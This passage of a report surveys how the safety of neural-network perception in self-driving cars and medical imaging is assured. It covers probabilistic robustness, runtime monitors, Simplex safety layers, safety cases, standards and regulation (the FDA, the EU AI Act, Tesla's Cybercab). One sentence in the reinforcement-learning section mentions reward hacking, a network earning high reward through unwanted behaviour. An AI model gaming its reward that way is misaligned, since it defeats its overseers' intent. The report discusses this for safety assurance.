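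Machine-checked proofs of ordinary software became much cheaper in 2026, as the AI company Anthropic reported that October. They could help verify the conventional code around a neural network, such as the controller that turns waypoints into steering commands.

The main problem with proofs about perception is that they need a precise statement of what to prove, and reducing the computation they take does not solve it. Engineers can state exactly what it means for a program to read outside its memory, and the rules for ACAS Xu refer to measurable quantities such as the distance to another aircraft. They cannot define "recognise every pedestrian" as exactly because, as Mohseni and colleagues noted, nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. The competition's image problems test whether small changes to a photograph with a known label alter the network's answer. Even a complete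 set of such proofs would not show that the network will recognise a pedestrian it has not seen before.

### Probabilistic robustness

Adversarial training, smoothing and verification all consider the worst change within a budget. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the network is still right after a random change:

$$R(x) = P_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big).$$

If one in 10,000 possible changes to an X-ray causes an error, the network fails a worst-case test on that image but has a probabilistic robustness of 99.99%. The probabilistic figure is more relevant when a scanner adds random noise, while the worst-case result is more relevant when an attacker can search for the harmful change.

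Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao measured probabilistic robustness for two networks in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (July 2026). They used PathMNIST, the collection of tissue slides that Mouton and colleagues also used. ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of unaltered slides correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation, 66.03% when the image was out of focus and 40.20% under motion blur. Under brightness changes, it was 62.84% in one direction and 76.83% in the other. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on unaltered slides, but its probabilistic robustness under motion blur was about the same, at 40.74%.

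These figures are far above the 0% that a standard network scored on PathMNIST under Mouton and colleagues' attacks, but they are still poor for a medical tool. They also depend on the assumed distribution of changes. If a laboratory's microscope rarely blurs images, the risk there is lower than the motion blur score suggests, and only measurements from that laboratory could correct this.

An average score of 63% could mean either that every slide has a 37% chance of failing or that 37% of slides always fail. Photographing a slide again may help in the first case but would not in the second.

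He and colleagues apply the same idea to whole vehicles and robots. Let $g(z)$ be 1 if a situation $z$ ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The residual risk is the average of $g$ over all the situations that the system will meet, and developers would try to prove that it is below a threshold θ:

$$\mathbb{E}[g(z)] < \theta.$$

One proposal cites a threshold for aircraft of one failure per billion flight hours. Confirming this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure. The proposal therefore combines statistical methods with models of the environment, but a model that leaves out dangerous situations would make the risk look too low. Weather and ordinary traffic would be treated as random, and people who try to defeat the safety measures as a worst case within realistic limits. This is a sensible way to include attackers, but the paper does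 not prove a limit on the risk for any car.

### Monitors and redundant sensors

A system can also use out-of-distribution detection while it is running to look for inputs unlike its training data. One method trains a second network, called an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild typical images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unfamiliar. Another method measures how far the image is from the training examples, much as Ma and colleagues did to detect attacked scans. Either method can flag a harmless image or miss a familiar-looking one that causes an error.

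Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, describe a monitor that uses a car's recent camera images to estimate the probability that the car will stay on the track for a certain number of future frames. They then adjust these estimates using conformal calibration, which compares them with recorded runs to calculate how large the error usually is. The resulting margin of error has a statistical guarantee, provided that new runs resemble the recorded ones.

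That condition is least likely to hold when the car most needs a warning. Mao and colleagues note that a fixed monitor becomes unreliable under distribution shift, so theirs adapts to new, unlabelled images. They report that this kept accuracy high and substantially reduced false positives under shift. They tested it only on two simple simulated tasks and small camera-driven model cars. Distribution shift is also a different problem from an attacker trying to fool both the monitor and the driving network.

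Redundancy uses a second sensor or program to catch what the first one misses. If $A$ and $B$ are misses by two pedestrian detectors,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. If the second detector misses 10% of the people that the first one misses, both fail once in 10,000 cases, 100 times as often. Two networks trained on similar data may share many errors, and transfer attacks exploit this. A lidar and a camera should share fewer, but the lidar only helps if the software uses its data, as Transfuser's crashes in Sahu and colleagues' simulations illustrate.

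### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed for control systems, pairs a complex controller that may fail with a simpler one that engineers can verify. The simpler controller monitors the complex one and takes over before the system reaches an unsafe state. The GPS rules that kept two driving agents in their lanes in CARLA were a crude version of this design.

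Perception Simplex applies it to obstacles that a driving network misses. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain that its safety layer finds obstacles by grouping lidar points by their geometry, without a neural network. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and the detection program. If the network has missed a dangerous obstacle, the safety layer brakes. The guarantee therefore holds only up to the speed at which the car can stop within the detection distance.

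For example, suppose $k$ = 0.02 and $b$ = 0.2 metres. The safety layer is guaranteed to detect an obstacle one metre high from 40 metres away. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car can stop in time from about 43 miles per hour. For an obstacle half a metre high, the detection distance falls to 15 metres and the safe speed to 24 miles per hour.

The drawback is that the car also brakes for harmless obstacles. Synergistic Simplex is meant to reduce this unnecessary braking by letting the safety layer use the network's lane estimates. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator with a driving network forced to drive as if the road were empty. They ran each combination ten times.

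| Driving system | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both safety layers prevented every collision. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car did not complete the route with either layer, because the test ended when it stopped. In a separate simulator, the safety layer gave the planner the obstacle's location so it could find another path, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

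Using the lane estimate creates a new risk if the network gets both the lanes and the obstacle wrong. Let $f_1$ be the chance that the lane error alone makes the car unsafe, $f_2$ the chance that an uncorrected missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. When both errors occur, the chance of unsafe behaviour is $f_1$ with Perception Simplex and

$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

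with Synergistic Simplex. If $f_1$ = 0.2, $f_2$ = 0.9 and $f_3$ = 0.5, these are 20% and 56%, compared with 92% for the network alone.

Bansal and colleagues exclude double errors from the guarantees of both designs. They call lane and obstacle detection independent because neither uses the other's output. But in their experiment, the same network produced both from the same scene, so a single attack or patch of glare could corrupt both.

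The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. It therefore does not cover false lidar signals or a pedestrian crossing the road, as in the Tempe crash. Needless braking is a safety problem too, because it gives engineers a reason to weaken the safeguard, as Uber's engineers did with the one-second delay in the Tempe car.

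## Safety cases, standards and what regulators require

A safety case explains why the evidence about a system is good enough for a particular use, such as driving a car on the road or running a classifier in a hospital. The evidence may include a network's accuracy under attack, a fleet's crash rate or a safety layer's record in simulation, but without that explanation it doesn't settle whether to deploy the system. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power use safety cases, and makers of cars and medical software increasingly do too.

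### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this robotaxi injures fewer people per mile than human drivers in Phoenix". Evidence is a fact that bears on the claim, such as a crash count. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it has to justify assuming that the human drivers in the comparison faced similar roads and that next year's software will drive like last year's.

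Errors in a safety argument often go unnoticed because assumptions are harder to check than crash counts. Writing the argument down lets an outsider challenge each step.

In older fields, engineers work from a full specification, list the ways each part can fail and write a safety case that holds until the design changes. Lee and colleagues give several reasons why this is harder for AI. Developers discover much of what a trained model does only by testing it. There may be no agreed right answer to test against, so developers often argue that the system is no worse than what it replaces. A supplier may also update its model without telling the companies that build on it. A hospital tool built on a general-purpose vision-language model has this problem, because last month's tests may have been run on a version that is no longer in use.

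### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine learning component, in 2021. Engineers write a piece of the argument at each of six stages:

1. Scoping: describe the system and its setting, and decide which safety requirements fall on the network.
2. Requirements: turn these into terms that a machine learning engineer can test, such as a maximum rate of missed detections.
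3. Data: set requirements for the training and test data, and justify them.
4. Learning: train the model, record the design choices and run internal tests.
5. Verification: have people outside the development team test the model against the requirements.
6. Deployment: test the whole system with the model in it, and log the model's errors.

If a stage fails, the engineers return to an earlier one. At the data stage, they check that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a melanoma classifier, for which at least three experts must check each image and should label it cancerous if in doubt. This rule is meant to reduce missed cancers, even though it causes more false alarms.

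Imrie and colleagues adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Such a network has no fixed set of labelled examples, so the data stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead. The developers are not allowed to see the verification plan while they build the system. The error log has to record sequences of actions, since a single action may look harmless on its own. The log can also reveal reward hacking, in which the network earns a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted.

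They demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out.

| Requirement | Developers' test, 1,000 runs | Verification, 500 random starts | Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of runs | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
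| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of runs | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements until the verification team started it close to the obstacle, when it failed two of them. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the data stage. The developers' own tests had found nothing wrong, which supports keeping the verification plan secret.

The passes do not establish that the vehicle meets its requirements. A score of 60.8% in 500 runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 57% to 65%, so the true rate could be below the required 60%. The limit of 20 time steps applies to every run, but the tests report only an average of 15.5, and many runs could have exceeded 20. The paper's formal requirements also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so read literally, they require a collision in at least 60% of runs. The reported results show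 that the team meant the opposite, but a proof of the wrong formula would have looked just as rigorous.

### An argument for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a company wants to claim that its car, driving in dry daylight at up to 30 miles per hour, will not hit a pedestrian because its camera network missed them. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs

$$13.4 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.4^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 22 \text{ metres}$$

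to stop. The engineers add a margin and require the network to report any pedestrian in the car's path by 25 metres, with at most one failure in 10,000 encounters. The argument then needs each of these steps.

| Step | Possible evidence | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 metres is far enough | Braking tests | Good |
| The data cover the pedestrians the car will meet | A check of ages, clothing, wheelchairs, bicycles and places to cross | Partial, since nobody can list every appearance |
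| The network misses at most one in 10,000 | About 30,000 independent encounters without a miss | Obtainable at high cost |
| Glare, dirt and blur do not raise the miss rate too far | Tests on degraded images | Partial, since the engineers choose the range |
| Nobody can cause a miss with a patch, garment or sign | None that is adequate | Missing |
| The whole car brakes in time | Track and simulator tests | Good for the situations tested |

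The 30,000 encounters must involve separate pedestrians or situations, because 50 frames of one person crossing the road are nearly the same test repeated. The second step failed in Tempe, where Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Leaderboard scores and standard smoothing certificates cannot supply the missing step, because neither covers a printed patch. A few hundred failed attacks with printed patches would be some evidence of robustness, but only against attackers no more skilled than the testers. The company can exclude deliberate attacks from its claim, but that leaves the risk for someone else to address. Or it can add a lidar safety layer such as Perception Simplex, so that the claim depends less on the camera network resisting attack.

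### An argument for a scan classifier

Suppose a hospital wants to use a pneumothorax classifier to sort the X-rays from an emergency ward. The ward takes 1,000 X-rays a week, and 2% show a collapsed lung. The hospital claims that the software gets these patients seen sooner and leaves nobody waiting dangerously long.

The hospital runs the software on past X-rays from the same ward that three radiologists have labelled. It finds 182 of 200 collapsed lungs, or 91%. Allowing for the margin of error, the true figure is at least 86%, which supports a requirement of 85%. But the patients the software misses now wait behind everyone it flags, including patients flagged by mistake. The hospital therefore adds a rule that a radiologist opens every X-ray within two hours.

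No robustness evidence links the test on past X-rays to performance on next year's images. The ward may replace a scanner or change how it compresses files, and someone could alter a file on purpose. A single robustness score would not be enough, since Mouton and colleagues found that a chest X-ray network trained to resist attacks was not the best one on degraded images.

The two-hour rule makes the gap in robustness evidence less dangerous. If an attack or a new scanner makes the software miss a collapsed lung, the patient waits up to two hours longer for a radiologist to read the image. The missing evidence would undermine the whole safety case if the hospital let the classifier clear X-rays without a radiologist. How much robustness evidence a system needs therefore depends on what happens after the network makes an error.

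### What the standards cover

ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics in cars, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. A network that misses a pedestrian in unusual clothing may have no fault in this sense, because every component worked as designed.

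ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault in the system, including those from foreseeable misuse by a driver. Engineers use analysis and testing to look for unknown hazardous situations and try to reduce their number. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to AI components. It covers data, testing and monitoring in use, and calls for an assurance argument. UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a complete safety case and lists many issues that the writers of the case must consider. It also requires measurements in service to check whether each claim in the case remains true, which could include a count of how often vehicles illegally pass school buses.

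In medicine, ISO 14971 covers risk management, and IEC 62304 covers how companies develop and maintain software. AAMI, a US association for medical instrumentation, published a guide in 2023 that applies ISO 14971 to machine learning.

| Standard | Subject | Deliberate attacks | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in vehicle electronics | Left to a separate cybersecurity standard | Only for random hardware failures |
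| ISO 21448 | Vehicle hazards without a fault | Outside its scope | None; the maker sets its own criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in vehicles | Covers robustness; leaves security mainly to the cybersecurity standard | None for network errors |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for self-driving vehicles | Requires a security plan but does not set its methods | None |
| ISO 14971 | Risk in medical devices | Includes security risks in general | None; the maker sets its own criteria |
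| IEC 62304 | Medical software development | No test for altered inputs | None |

The strictest level of ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Engineers can estimate a system's failure rate from tables for its chips and wires, but no comparable table exists for neural networks.

The cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434, sets out how to assess threats but does not prescribe a test for adversarial examples. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI and functional safety, discusses adversarial inputs, but only as guidance. A carmaker could therefore follow every vehicle standard in the table without measuring how its perception network responds to a printed adversarial patch.

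### FDA review of medical devices

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A gap in testing can therefore carry over from one product to the next. If nobody tested the older device against altered images, equivalence to it is little evidence that the newer one handles them safely.

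The maker of a new type of device may have to meet numerical targets agreed for that product. The retinal screening program that the FDA authorised in April 2018 had to exceed 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity in a trial, and it achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. These targets cover ordinary accuracy, and the FDA has no general threshold for robustness to attack.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers their whole life, from training data to monitoring after sale. It lists data poisoning and evasion attacks among the threats makers should consider. FDA guidance is not binding, but federal law requires makers of internet-capable devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses and a list of their software components. The FDA's separate cybersecurity guidance, updated in June 2025, explains what evidence to include.

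The agency also lets makers agree on model changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, for which it issued final guidance in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests that each must pass and the possible effects on safety. For example, the maker of the pneumothorax classifier could plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if it still found 88% of collapsed lungs, without filing a new application for each update. Tests on clean images alone could miss the kind of fragility that Cui and colleagues found in some adapted models.

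### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has the clearest rules on attacks against AI systems. Article 15 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among the attacks that makers should take measures against. Makers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

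*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates robustness to adversarial changes from robustness to natural ones, such as distribution shift. Article 15 of the Act makes a similar division, covering errors and faults under robustness and adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A manufacturer that tests only on blurred scans therefore hasn't tested for the adversarial examples the Article also covers.

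Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy or robustness, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Makers who follow official European standards will be presumed to comply. However, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By then, only one standard had appeared, on quality management.

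Partly because of this delay, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems and changed which products they cover.

| Product | Does Article 15 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in medical devices | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | No; vehicle law is to add matching requirements | None set |
| Machinery, including industrial robots | No; machinery law is to add matching requirements | By 2 August 2028 |

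The Act lists vehicle law in Section B of its Annex I, a group of laws whose products are mostly exempt from the Act's direct requirements. The regulation provides only that those laws will incorporate matching requirements "in due course". A summary that gives 2 August 2028 for every regulated product can therefore mislead readers about cars.

Medical devices have exceptions too. A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. A scan classifier that went on sale in July 2028 could stay on the market for years without meeting Article 15. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements because medical device law already gives equal protection.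 Equal protection against adversarial examples would be hard to demonstrate, since medical device law requires information security but does not mention adversarial examples.

### UN and UK rules for automated vehicles

Many countries outside the United States approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, under regulations negotiated in a UN forum. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cyber threats throughout a vehicle's life, and Regulation 156 covers software updates. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It includes a numerical model of a competent driver, who takes 0.75 seconds to react when another car cuts in and then brakes at up to 0.774 g. The system has to avoid the crashes that this driver would avoid. This threshold is more useful than a detection score because it applies to the whole car's behaviour, but it assumes ordinary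 traffic.

In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft of a broader regulation for automated driving and scheduled a vote by the full forum for June. The draft requires a safety case, tests, monitoring in service and an audit of how the company manages safety. Even on that timetable, the regulation could not take effect before 2027.

The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles are unusual in giving a number for overall risk. They suggest an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the same reasoning as in RAND's calculation, confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. Manufacturers can use other evidence, so the limit is a guide for their argument rather than a test they have to pass.

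The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a qualitative standard, requiring ministers to write safety principles intended to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than the average driver, the benchmark in most of Waymo's published comparisons. But nobody records how often careful and competent drivers crash, so regulators will have to estimate that rate. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

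### US self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, NHTSA sets performance standards, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates if it has doubts. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. A rule issued in 2024 adds automatic braking for pedestrians, with tests at set speeds and an original deadline of September 2029. No federal standard tests whether software can drive a car through a city. Some states, including California, require their own permits.

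On September 3, 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the inquiry covers 1,000 vehicles and lists as a main question how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to such a car.

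The agency then ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, puts the potential penalty at $139 million. One request concerns a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes. Others concern mirrors, turn signals that switch off when the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls for certification. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that Tesla answered by the extended deadline of October 30. The public version of its reply is one sentence stating that the entire file is confidential.

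Tesla could have asked for an exemption instead. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that exemptions cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year, far fewer than Tesla hopes to build. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had also certified its own vehicle and faced an investigation. It later petitioned NHTSA and won approval in July 2026, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026). NHTSA is rewriting several standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, but the existing ones remain in force until it finishes.

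The reported questions are about equipment designed for a human driver. Even if Tesla satisfies NHTSA on all of them, the public will learn nothing about whether the Cybercab's network recognises a pedestrian in glare or is fooled by a fake sign. Waymo's cars have ordinary controls, so they avoid this dispute, but no federal agency approved their driving software in advance either. Regulators can step in after failures, as they did over the school buses.

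Secrecy is another weakness of the American system. A safety case is useful partly because outsiders can look for gaps in it, but when the file is confidential, only the agency can do this. Lee and colleagues propose a registry where regulators and auditors could share independently checked safety cases. Companies could then get outside scrutiny without revealing their designs to competitors.

### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

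People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this criticism of safety cases since at least 2011. She recommends that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

The usual example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military patrol plane. In 2006, about a year after contractors and officials completed the safety case, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review in 2009 found that the document was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. The people who wrote it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A self-driving car company with millions of uneventful miles could make the same mistake, especially about attacks, because ordinary driving reveals little about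 them.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod team did the work badly and that engineers can build doubt into the method, for example by listing every reason they can think of why a claim might be false and accepting the claim only after dealing with each one. The table for the pedestrian detector works a little like this, because the row marked "Missing" is more useful to a regulator than the rows marked "Good". Keeping verification plans secret also helps, as the delivery vehicle case showed.

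These replies are convincing about what a good safety case can do, but less so about what companies will write when a launch depends on it. Independent reviewers paid by the company have some of the same incentives. There is also little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, because the countries and industries that use them differ in many other ways from those that do not. But the alternatives have the same bias, and it is harder to see. For example, a maker that certifies its own car also wants to conclude that the car is safe, and does not have to publish its reasoning.

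### The cost of waiting for proof

Requiring too much evidence of safety can also lead to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in 2017 that the United States would save more lives by allowing self-driving cars when they were slightly safer than human drivers than by waiting until they were nearly perfect. In some of their scenarios, waiting led to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths over several decades.

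A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let $D$ be the number of road deaths a year, $s$ the share of driving that automated cars take over, and $k$ their death rate relative to human drivers. The number of lives saved each year is

$$D\,s\,(1-k).$$

If 40,000 people die on the roads each year and automated cars do 5% of the driving, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers save 200 lives a year, and cars that are 80% safer save 1,600. Cars that are 10% more dangerous cause 200 more deaths. The argument for rapid deployment therefore depends on $k$, the automated cars' death rate relative to that of human drivers, being below 1, which the safety case has to establish. The calculation also leaves out attacks, faults that affect a whole fleet at once, and public reaction to a bad crash, such as the reactions that ended the Uber and Cruise programmes.

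Companies can often gather safety evidence through a limited release, without waiting for proof or releasing a product to everyone. Suppose a company runs 100 cars for 50,000 miles each in a year. Even if the cars were twice as deadly as human drivers, they would cause only about one extra death every 18 years. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes over the same 5 million miles, so the company would soon be able to detect a much higher or lower crash rate. It could then expand in steps and stop if the rate rose.

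Hospitals can likewise introduce software through a randomised trial, as in MASAI. Hundreds instead adopted Epic's sepsis model before outsiders had tested it properly. The ward with the pneumothorax classifier could run the software silently, with no effect on patients, until it had processed images of 200 collapsed lungs, which would take ten weeks at 20 a week. Requiring proof that no altered image could ever fool the classifier would delay its use indefinitely, because no existing method can provide that proof.
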